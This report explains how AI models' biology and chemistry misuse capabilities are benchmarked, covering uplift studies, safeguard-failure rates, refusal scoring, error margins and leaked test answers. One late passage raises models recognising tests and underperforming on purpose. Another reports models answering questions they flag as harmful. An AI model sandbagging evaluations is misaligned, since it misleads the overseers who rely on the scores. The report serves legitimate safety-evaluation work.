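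The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reports in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) that OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. Models have to read the data, notice errors and decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model released the same year, earned 43.8%.

The individual failures are more informative than the average score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to choose a bacterial colony using the results of a DNA test. It correctly saw two different patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong experimental outcomes and picked the wrong colony. In another, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, a user who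 saw only the final count might not suspect an error.

Other tests from 2026 found similar weaknesses. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gave models 161 images of the kind that biotechnology companies produce in their daily work. The models could not interpret them accurately, although scientists in the relevant fields found the tasks straightforward. *BIABench* (2026) gave agents the raw microscope images from published studies, along with the biologists' requests, and compared their output with the published results. Agents fell short of experts in handling complex data, in reliability and in checking their own work.

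A high score on such tests would mean that a beginner could photograph a result and get a trustworthy reading without knowing how to describe it. That would remove one of the main reasons to doubt that troubleshooting scores carry over to real users. A low score means that someone still has to describe the result correctly. Specialists can do that easily, so the model could still help them.

### Agents at a computer

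Much of modern biology is done on a computer, where an AI agent can do the work itself instead of advising someone. SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests three such tasks: designing DNA pieces that will join together, getting past the screening of DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with biologists who have doctorates and at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience. Every model beat the median biologist on every task. Models did best where good documentation exists and worst on the screening task, which has no published method.

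The comparison somewhat favors the models because all three tasks involved writing Python code, and the biologists fell furthest behind on coding. SecureBio also suspects that the biologists differed in motivation, and a paid volunteer may not try as hard as someone with a strong reason to succeed. However, the robot task also worked on a real machine, where the DNA assembled correctly in three separate runs. In each run, a human assistant sent photographs of the robot to an OpenAI model, passed error messages back to it and ran the resulting program.

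A high score on an agentic benchmark shows that a model can complete a step for a user who couldn't do it alone, not just answer questions about it. A low score is ambiguous because it may reflect mistakes unrelated to biology. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks for badly indented code, which a user with some programming experience could fix in seconds.

Newer agentic benchmarks put more weight on judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes problems in which an agent must decide whether a pattern in the data is biology or noise and whether the data can answer the question. *GeneBench-Pro*, the paper on the test's design, reports that outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. Turner describes another OpenAI test, EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents a new method for a prediction task. Graders score the method's accuracy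 and novelty separately, so a model can't do well just by applying a standard technique competently.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a start-up's test unrelated to LAB-Bench, uses 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. An agent gets the records that existed at the time and has to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An evaluator who gave no hints would therefore underestimate what an agent could do for a user who knew roughly where to look.

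### How quickly models overtook the tests

Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) is the most systematic record of the early years. Justen ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on the biology questions in WMDP and on LAB-Bench's DNA cloning category. Scores on some of the older tests, including WMDP, levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign of saturation and errors in the questions, which would mean the best models had reached the practical maximum.

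RAND published its own survey the same year, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, which also found that leading models outperformed experts on various biology benchmarks. RAND's 2026 publications include several on agents that use biological tools, as well as the study of saturated tasks by Ellison and colleagues.

Models are quickly reaching top scores on agentic tests too. SecureBio reports that two models have scored perfectly in every run of ABC-Bench's robot task, and a third has done the same on designing DNA fragments. Some newer tests aim to be more realistic. Liu, Ho and colleagues introduce 750 expert-written tasks in *LifeSciBench*, arguing that most biology benchmarks ask narrow factual questions while real research is often ambiguous. An evaluator choosing a test today should still expect to replace it within a year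 or two.

### Current scores and the single "biology level"

The latest report in SecureBio's series, from December 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, an early version of the model scored about 61% on the VCT, far above the expert baseline, which SecureBio now puts at 21.6%. It also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of the model's score. Results on the other tests were mixed.

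| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52% | about 54% | about 61%, up roughly 3 points |
| HPCT | 65% | no new record | slightly higher |
| MBCT | 56% | about 60% | lower |
| WCB | 53% | 68% | lower |

Small changes in this table deserve caution. A three-point change on the VCT is about ten questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on WCB. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but the pre-release version scored 53% in April. A different version or test set-up can apparently change a score by more than the gap between two generations of models.

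SecureBio also leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That makes sense for a capability evaluation, but it can mislead if a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on HPCT while refusing more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may have been easier than the rest.

A model's scores on different biology tests can move in opposite directions, which is a problem for developers whose policies treat biology as one capability with one threshold. SecureBio's dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its tests into a single number. Such an index is convenient for following a trend, but it can hide important changes. Suppose one model scores 75%, 65%, 50% and 50% on four tests, and its successor scores 81%, 67%, 46% and 46%. Both average 60%. If the first two tests cover dangerous pathogens and the others cover routine methods, the successor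 is more worrying despite having the same average.

It seems better for a developer to set a separate threshold for each kind of help in the threat model, and to base safeguards on the most worrying result, than to treat a model as dangerous only when it scores high on every test. An attacker may need every skill, but doesn't have to get them all from the same model. Someone who finds GPT-6.2 Astra weaker on routine molecular biology can get those answers from an older model, a textbook or a friend. A fall on one test therefore does little to offset a rise on another, particularly when plenty of other help is available for the weaker subject.

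### What the tests leave out

None of the question sets covers obtaining materials and equipment. RAND has begun to test part of this with a 2026 study of how agents handle acquiring DNA using laboratory equipment, but a project also needs money, suppliers and a place to work. SecureBio says that ABC-Bench covers only a small part of what an attacker would have to do and leaves out many technical and logistical barriers.

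These tests also leave out manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) write in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that text-based help "can only get you so far" with work that depends on practised hands. A model can correctly tell a student to handle cells more gently, but the student may still not know how much force to use.

Critics of the VCT argue that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be fairly expert. SecureBio concedes this "to some degree" but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where the VCT's problems arise. That is true only of beginners who persist that long, and no question-and-answer test measures persistence. A good score also does not mean that people will use a model. In 2025 SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken the test whether a model as good as they were would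 speed up their research. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using a language model in the laboratory.

Judgement over a long project is the hardest of these to test. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, which introduces a successor to LAB-Bench, says evaluation should move into physical laboratories. One international team has tried this with harmless chemistry. DeepTech reports that the team's AI Scientists' Last Exam connected seven models to automated laboratories, where the models chose recipes, received real measurements and decided what to try next. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 for optimising recipes in simulation and about 16 with real equipment.

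The team also introduced a hidden error in how the machines dispensed liquid. Models recovered in 12 of the 20 affected runs, but Gemini, which had the best score for optimising real experiments, failed in all three of its runs. Claude found that an old recipe now gave a different result and concluded that something had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round.

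Each of the 4,079 experiments took about eleven minutes of machine time because the team had chosen cheap, fast reactions in solution. Most tasks allowed twelve rounds. An experiment with growing cells can easily take three days per round, and at that pace a twelve-round run would last more than five weeks.

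## Choosing chemistry tests

Evaluators have fewer tests to choose from in chemistry than in biology. Public chemistry tests mostly measure what a model knows, whether its advice would keep a laboratory worker safe, or whether it refuses hazardous requests. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. No public test directly measures how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

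### Knowledge and reasoning

The best-known chemistry test is ChemBench, which Mirza and colleagues published in 2025. It has more than 2,700 questions, on subjects from organic chemistry to laboratory analysis. Nineteen chemists answered a subset of 236 questions for comparison and could search the web for some of them. On average, the best models outscored the best of these chemists, though they failed some basic tasks. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because a test that spans all of chemistry puts any one specialist at a disadvantage. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids this problem by matching its questions to each expert's field.

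Mirza and colleagues also prompted models to rate their confidence in their answers, and found that some models' ratings had little to do with whether the answers were right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right. An experienced chemist may notice many of the 40 errors, but a student who checks only answers with low ratings will miss them.

Up-to-date ChemBench scores are hard to find. The online tracker TakeoverBench lists a top ChemBench score of 66% on its page *Chemical weapons development*, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. The tracker had gone 13 months without a new result. The name ChemBench is also ambiguous, since *ChemLLM* (2024) introduced a different benchmark with the same name, containing 4,100 multiple-choice questions about molecules and reactions.

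Newer scores come from DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm. Scale AI developed it with input from US government specialists (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). More than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. This top score is almost the same as the 66% on ChemBench, but the two tests use different questions, so the similarity doesn't show that progress has stalled.

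### Safe laboratory practice

A model can know a lot of chemistry and still overlook an unsafe experimental set-up. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests for this with 404 realistic laboratory scenarios and 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules. Each scenario has one task on spotting hidden dangers and another on responding to a complex, high-stakes situation.

All 19 models in the original study made mistakes and adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Extra training on safety examples helped the smaller models considerably. Leading models have changed a great deal since then, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The scenarios are still closer to what a laboratory needs than the multiple-choice questions are. If an assistant spots each hazard 90% of the time and an experiment involves five independent hazards, it will spot all five only 59% of the time. A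 university would therefore still need a trained person to check the plan, even if the assistant scored well.

The safety advice that earns a model a high score could also help someone with bad intentions, because anyone working with dangerous chemicals has to avoid injuring themselves.

### Refusing hazardous requests

*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests both knowledge and refusal. It has more than 30,000 prompts, built from about 500 templates and 1,700 chemicals. Models answer yes-or-no questions about a chemical's properties and about whether a use is permitted, then respond to requests to describe how to make a chemical. About a quarter of the chemicals in those requests are harmless.

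On the yes-or-no questions, even GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did not do much better than guessing. One small model, Vicuna, seemed to do surprisingly well, but Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias in its guesses. They scored answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model with no knowledge of chemistry gets an F1 of 0.67 by always answering "yes", but only about 0.50 by guessing at random.

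For the requests to make a chemical, GPT-4o graded the quality and safety of each response using a database of hazard classifications. Combining these grades with the yes-or-no results into one "chemical safety" score would be a mistake. A wrong answer about a pesticide's toxicity can injure the person who asked, whereas a correct answer about how to make a controlled substance can help that person injure others. A more knowledgeable model will do better on the toxicity questions but may do worse on the requests to make a chemical unless it refuses more often.

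Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, provides current safeguard figures. The company tries to get models to help with chemical or biological weapons despite their safeguards, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its chemical and biological results each cover 54 models, including three released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical safeguards fail | Biological safeguards fail | Chemical attempts for an even chance of one failure |
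|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | about 49 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | about 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | about 12 |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, about a quarter of the 4,508 participants made all 157,308 successful attempts, so skill matters. Developers can also close the accounts of people who keep trying.

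These percentages measure how often safeguards fail, although Gray Swan advertises the tracker as testing models "for harmful capabilities". A model that knew no chemistry could have its safeguards fail on every attempt and still be little use to an attacker, while a model whose safeguards fail 1.4% of the time might give excellent help when they do. Comparing the dangers of two models requires knowing both how often each one helps and how good the help is.

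Models can also recognise a risk and answer anyway. Sehwag reports that models often identified DualChem questions as potentially harmful but still gave substantive answers to most of them. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) describes an audit of 22 models for the same gap. It tested whether models that mentioned a compound's legal status when identifying it also withheld help with making or obtaining it in a separate task. Asking only whether a compound is regulated tests a model's knowledge of the law, which is a poor substitute for testing refusals.

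### From a chemistry score to a weapon

TakeoverBench lists ChemBench under chemical weapons development, but ChemBench mostly tests ordinary chemistry, so a model could raise its score by getting better at undergraduate problems. Much of the chemistry relevant to weapons is also decades old and published, so a model that can recall it may save a determined person time without giving them information they couldn't have found themselves.

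Access to materials, safe handling and scale are harder to test. In *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a chemist argues that knowing a compound is toxic is very different from being able to plan its synthesis, work out why a reaction failed or scale up production. Quantity also matters more than in biology. A chemical can't multiply after release as a pathogen can, so the amount produced limits the harm.

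Scaling up chemical production is difficult even for harmless products. Doubling every dimension of a vessel multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, leaving half as much surface per litre to carry heat away. A reaction that was easy to control in a flask may then overheat. A model can answer questions about this correctly and still be unable to help someone who lacks the equipment.

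A low score on a general chemistry test would be some evidence that a model isn't dangerous, as a low score on WMDP's biology questions is, but leading models no longer get low scores. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could give serious help with a weapon. If 95% of models that could give such help outscore chemists on a general test, and 80% of models that couldn't also outscore them, then learning that its model outscores chemists should raise the developer's estimate only to about 12%.

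The same chemist doubts that asking models about a list of 500 dangerous chemicals would be enough, and suggests testing capabilities instead, such as planning a synthesis, troubleshooting, and reading the graphs and images that laboratory instruments produce. Evaluators could do much of this testing with harmless compounds. They should include unfamiliar ones, because a model that recognises the names on a list may not be able to deal with a new molecule.

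Evaluators have also neglected to test whether models can help people stop chemical weapons. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on chemical testing, points out that existing benchmarks don't test whether a model can help an analyst find signs of a weapons programme in trade records or satellite images. Such a benchmark would need to count false alarms. If one facility in 1,000 were part of a programme, a model that caught 90% of such facilities and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise more than 50 false alarms for each correct one.

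### Biology tests standing in for chemistry

Developers publish much more about their biology tests than their chemistry tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined reports on three leading models from spring 2025. It lists the benchmarks from those reports in 12 entries and labels only one, the set of WMDP questions that Google used, as including chemistry.

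OpenAI's recent publications have the same imbalance. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026), for a life-sciences model, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Judging by their titles, they cover laboratory procedures, troubleshooting, knowledge of biological risks, virology, and predictions about proteins, viruses and other biological systems. None is named for a chemistry topic, though a test with a general title could include some chemistry. Medicinal chemistry appears under beneficial capabilities instead, as it did in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on biological and chemical capabilities, but the headings for the tests behind its two risk levels, High and Critical, refer only to biology.

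The medicinal chemistry results may also be relevant to misuse, because designing a drug involves planning how to make it. OpenAI's MedChemBench includes such planning, along with balancing a molecule's effects against its toxicity, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. The June 2026 version of GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. These low scores can't rule out help with weapons, because drug discovery requires new molecules that meet many demands at once, while someone seeking to cause harm could use published chemistry.

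There is a reasonable case for concentrating on biology, since an engineered pathogen could spread around the world. *Mind the Chemical Gap* accepts this but warns that a joint threshold based on biology tests could miss a rise in chemical ability. How serious this is depends on what the developer claims. If a model reaches the High level on biology tests and the developer strengthens its safeguards for chemistry too, the worst result is some unnecessary refusals.

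The Critical level is more of a problem if a developer concludes that a model falls below it for both biology and chemistry. Ruling out that level for chemistry requires tests on which a chemically dangerous model would rarely score low. Biology tests provide some indirect evidence, because models that are good at one science tend to be good at others. This evidence is weaker if the developer has trained the model heavily on drug design, which could improve its chemistry without improving its virology.

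A separate chemical threshold would help only if the test behind it were still informative. *Mind the Chemical Gap* cites a 2025 risk report that based such a threshold on experts' score of 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Each question has four options, so someone who knew about 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about that score. TakeoverBench already describes the chemistry questions as close to saturated, so crossing the threshold would reveal little about a current model.

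Outside tests don't necessarily measure a model's chemistry capability. For example, SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra covered biological misuse, and Gray Swan's 1.4% figure for the same model concerns only its safeguards.

### Whether AI helps people do chemistry

DualChem comes closest to an uplift study in chemistry. People with bachelor's degrees in the subject scored about 32% on its tasks without a language model and about 48% with one. Sehwag's announcement omits the number of participants, the margin of error and the resources available to people without AI. If each condition had produced 50 independent answers, the 16-point gap would have had a margin of error of about 19 points and could have been due to chance. With 1,000 answers per condition, the margin would have been about four points.

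If the people without AI couldn't search the internet, part of the gain might also have come from having any reference source, not from AI in particular. People with AI scored slightly below the average model working alone and far below the best one. They may have used a weaker model or failed to get the most out of a strong one.

Biology has better evidence on how much models help people. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). As in chemistry, models working alone often beat the novices who used them. The gain in the chemistry study was only about 1.5-fold, but its participants already had degrees and did different tasks, so the smaller gain doesn't show that AI helps less in chemistry.

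Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how well people with and without AI carry out chemistry in a laboratory, so developers can't say that studies have found no practical uplift. Critics also can't treat DualChem's 16 points as a measure of how much closer AI brings people to a weapon, because the extra correct answers may concern steps that were never the main obstacle.

Researchers could start with a harmless experiment in which students make and purify an ordinary compound, some with an AI model and others with only textbooks and the internet. Comparing the groups' yield, purity and safety mistakes would show whether AI improves practical work, but not how much it helps people obtain controlled materials or produce large quantities.

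## Running the test and reading its margin of error

Two careful teams can give the same biology or chemistry questions to the same model and publish scores several points apart because they ran the test differently. Chance adds more uncertainty, because another set of equally good questions would have produced a slightly different score.

### Choices that move a score

The wording of a prompt often has little effect on accuracy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), average accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. But the paper also cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. Evaluators can't tell in advance how much the prompt will matter, so they should try several on a small sample first.

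Tools matter too, since a model that can search the web or run code may answer questions it would otherwise miss.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how scores change when models can use millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, which grades answers in health conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do. None of the tests covered biological misuse, and the effect on a virology test could be anywhere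 in this range.

Extra attempts helped even on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep revising their answers and counted the best one, the share of answers that reached a set standard rose by about 14 points. Most of that gain came within three submissions. However, models often found a good answer and then made it worse, so scores were lower when only the first or last submission counted. A user without the answer key can't always tell which answer to keep, though someone who can try each suggestion in a laboratory has a better chance.

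Free-text answers also require a choice of grader, usually another model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the grader typically moved safety scores more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), though they call this suggestive because they had only 13 models. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on agentic evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of how far graders agreed beyond chance.

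The scoring rule can change a result even when the grader stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for the same answers on HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians' questions. The score is 68.2 as graded and 64.7 after a deduction for length, which OpenAI makes because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria.

Evaluators also have to report whether they used questions with images. SecureBio publishes separate results for the full Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and for its text-only questions.

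Finally, a model's name doesn't always identify which version was tested. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biological tasks, found that a later version of xAI's Grok 4.6 was much better than earlier versions with the same name at refusing disguised harmful requests while still helping with routine research.

### What to do with refusals

A model with its safeguards on may refuse questions it could have answered. Many evaluators therefore report a refusal-corrected score, which is the share of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse.

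Suppose a model with safeguards takes the invented 200-question benchmark on failed DNA reactions. It answers 120 questions, 90 of them correctly, and refuses the other 80. The developer then tests a version without safeguards, which gives the same 120 answers and gets 44 of the remaining 80 right.

| Treatment of the 80 refusals | Correct answers | Questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 90 | 200 | 45% |
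| Dropped (refusal-corrected) | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| Removed by testing a version without safeguards | 134 | 200 | 67% |

The 45% score is what an ordinary user would get. The 67% score is the best measure of what the model can do, and of what a user might get if the safeguards failed. The refusal-corrected score of 75% is too high because the refused questions were harder than the others, and it would have been too low if they had been easier. An outside evaluator with no access to the version without safeguards could conclude only that the model's ability lies between 45%, if it would have got every refused question wrong, and 85%, if it would have got them all right.

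If the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards were 50%, counting refusals as wrong would put the model below it. The developer could then conclude that the model doesn't need the safeguards that lowered its score.

Refusals have changed scores by this much on ordinary medical questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model refused 222 of them. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong, the lowest of four models, and 96.6% with refusals dropped, the highest. GPT-5 scored 96.0%, so Fable 5's lead was too small to mean much. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly, which suggests that the refused questions were not especially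 hard.

Excluding refusals gives an unreliable score when few answers remain. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and only six answers could be scored. A reworded prompt produced 104 more answers, and 39% of those put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 21% to 28% for the other models on the whole test. But those 104 cases may have been easier than average, so Okonkwo and colleagues warn against treating the result as typical.

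According to Anthropic's release documentation, flagged questions go to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests, where the replies to all 1,945 refused questions were labelled as Fable 5. Evaluators should therefore check which model returned each reply instead of relying on the documentation.

Evaluators define refusal differently. In the safeguard test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a jury of three models decided by majority, and a reply counted as a refusal if it was empty or offered only general background or a safer alternative. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests whether agents refuse hazardous biology tasks, reports that the same model could refuse in one run and comply in another.

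SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then completed part or all of it. On several tasks, its average score was higher than the share of runs in which it didn't refuse. A refusal-corrected score leaves out all runs with refusals, so it misses some of the help that a user would have received. For a misuse test, evaluators should grade the content of these responses.

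### The margin of error on one score

Even with every choice fixed, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

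GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, which has 322 questions:

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 322) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 56% to 66%. On the 101 text-only questions, the same score would have a margin of about 9.5 points.

Published margins are often much narrower than this. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after running the test at least ten times. With 322 questions, a margin that small can only describe how much the average varied between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently, from noise due to the choice of questions. Run-to-run noise is enough for judging the model on those 322 questions alone, but a developer who wants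 to know how good it is at virology needs to account for both.

Repeating the test reduces only the error from variation between runs. If SecureBio's 0.3 points is the standard error over ten runs, the score of a single run would typically vary by about one point. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total standard error only from 2.8 points to about 2.6. Adding questions would reduce it far more, but good virology questions are expensive to write.

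The simple formula can also make the margin too narrow, because it assumes that questions are independent when some are related. In one reading test where several questions shared each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple one. Each VCT contributor wrote about seven questions on average, drawn from their own laboratory work, so a model that knows one contributor's methods well may get several related questions right. The true margin is probably somewhat wider than 5 points.

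Grading adds a further error that doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. When Messing accounted for the choice of grader and prompt in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct margins were two to three times as wide. In the safety application, using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each roughly halved the error, at nine times the cost. The VCT's multiple-response format largely avoids this problem because a program can check the selected options. World-Class Biology is more exposed to it because its 96 questions are open-ended. At a score of 68%, its margin is already about 9 points before accounting for disagreement between graders.

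### Whether a three-point gain is real

SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher on the VCT than GPT-6 Astra, or about 61% against 58%. If the two models had answered separate sets of 322 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points:

√(2.7² + 2.75²) ≈ 3.9

The 95% interval would then run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11, so the result would be consistent with no improvement.

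When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can make a paired comparison. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose a newer model gets ten more questions right than an older one, a gain of 3.1 points. If the newer model alone is right on 40 questions and the older model alone is right on 30, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, and the gain could easily be luck. If those numbers are 15 and 5, the margin is about 2.7 points, slightly less than the gain, so the gain is probably real. The two models' scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators should publish results question by question, or at least the margin on the difference.

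Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two similar models than for measuring a single model's score. Many of the questions on which the two disagree are ones that each gets right about half the time, so averaging over several runs removes much of the chance variation. In Wang's example, the models solve about half of 164 programming problems. With one run each and no pairing, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

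If the VCT behaves the same way, its larger number of questions would lower the last range to about 1.5 to 3 points. A three-point gain would then be just large enough to detect. SecureBio ran each model at least ten times on the same questions, so it has the data to check this assumption.

Even a statistically significant gain might not mean that the newer model knows more virology. SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and their refusal-corrected scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. Changing the safeguards may therefore affect the score as much as switching to the newer model did. It seems safest to treat the two models as about equally good at virology until a paired comparison shows otherwise.

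### Comparing scores from different testers

Comparisons are harder when different organisations run the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists VCT scores of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5. The highest scores on SecureBio's December chart are about 62%. Someone comparing these figures directly would conclude that a model from August was well ahead of the best models released by November.

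| Model | VCT score | Tester | Published details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI | "High" thinking effort, no production safeguards; no number of runs or margin of error |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | xAI | Same as for Grok 4.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | SecureBio | At least ten runs, refusals dropped, biology filters off |

The gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra is about six points. Even if xAI and SecureBio had used identical set-ups and all 322 questions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points without comparing the models' answers question by question. Grok 4.6 may be better at virology, but xAI may also have found a better prompt for its model, allowed more thinking, or used a different version of the test, since several are in circulation. xAI also reports a score of 47.8% on an internal test called Biosecurity VCT, which is easy to confuse with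 the original.

SecureBio runs every model on its dashboard through the same pipeline and configuration, so comparisons within the dashboard are much more reliable than comparisons with a developer's own figure. But a shared set-up may suit some models better than others, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that it can still fail to bring out everything a model can do. Evaluators should therefore use the same set-up for all models when ranking them, but look for each model's best set-up when trying to rule out a dangerous ability. Publishing both results makes sense. If xAI's 67.4% came from better elicitation, it would be the more relevant number for judging Grok 4.6's risk, even though it shouldn't be compared with SecureBio's scores.

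### Errors outside the margin

A confidence interval doesn't account for mistakes in running the test. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. On 22 September, it replaced the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluations, and the card now shows only the corrected values. xAI corrected four results, none of them in biology, five days after publishing its card for Grok 4.6. Anyone relying on a published score should check the change log first, and a developer should repeat any test that a release decision depends on.

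Models may also recognise tests or underperform on purpose. Either would weaken a rule-out, because a low score might then understate what the model can do. More questions and more runs wouldn't help, since a model that consistently underperforms will get a low score with a narrow margin of error.

In the earlier invented example, a low score on the well-run test left a 2% chance that the model was dangerous. If deliberate underperformance raised the share of dangerous models scoring low from 5% to 15%, that chance would rise to about 6%. A developer that adds safeguards when the chance of danger exceeds 5% would then add them even after a low score. After a high score, the chance of danger would change little, from 37% to about 35%.

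## Checking for leaked answers, shortcuts and faulty questions

Problems with the questions can also make a score wrong by more than its margin of error. A model will score too high if it has already seen the answers or can find them without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. If the answer key is wrong, a good model will score too low.

### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on large amounts of web text, which may include a public benchmark's download page, a paper that prints sample questions, or a forum where people argue about the answers. A developer might also keep the questions that evaluators send to a model and train on them later.

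Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share p of the rest right. Its observed score is c + (1 − c)p. If c is 20% and p is 40%, the score is 52%:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52

The same leak would raise a true accuracy of 90% only to 92%. Leaks therefore distort scores most on hard tests, which evaluators write because models have saturated the easier ones. The formula also assumes that the leaked questions are as difficult as the others. If the model had memorised only questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its score would be 60%.

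If a developer's threshold on a misuse test is 50%, this leak would lead the developer to add safeguards that the model's true ability doesn't justify. On a medical test, the same leak would lead hospitals to expect 12 more correct answers per 100 cases than a diagnostic assistant would give. The false alarm on the misuse test does less harm, but once people know a test has leaked, a developer can blame any high score on the leak and ignore a real warning.

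The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search misses translations, paraphrases and screenshots.

Benchmark authors can also put a marker string, a unique run of random characters, in each file. Developers can then filter out documents that contain it, and evaluators can test whether a model can reproduce it. A model that reproduces the marker has probably trained on the file. But neither method works if someone has copied a question into a forum without the marker.

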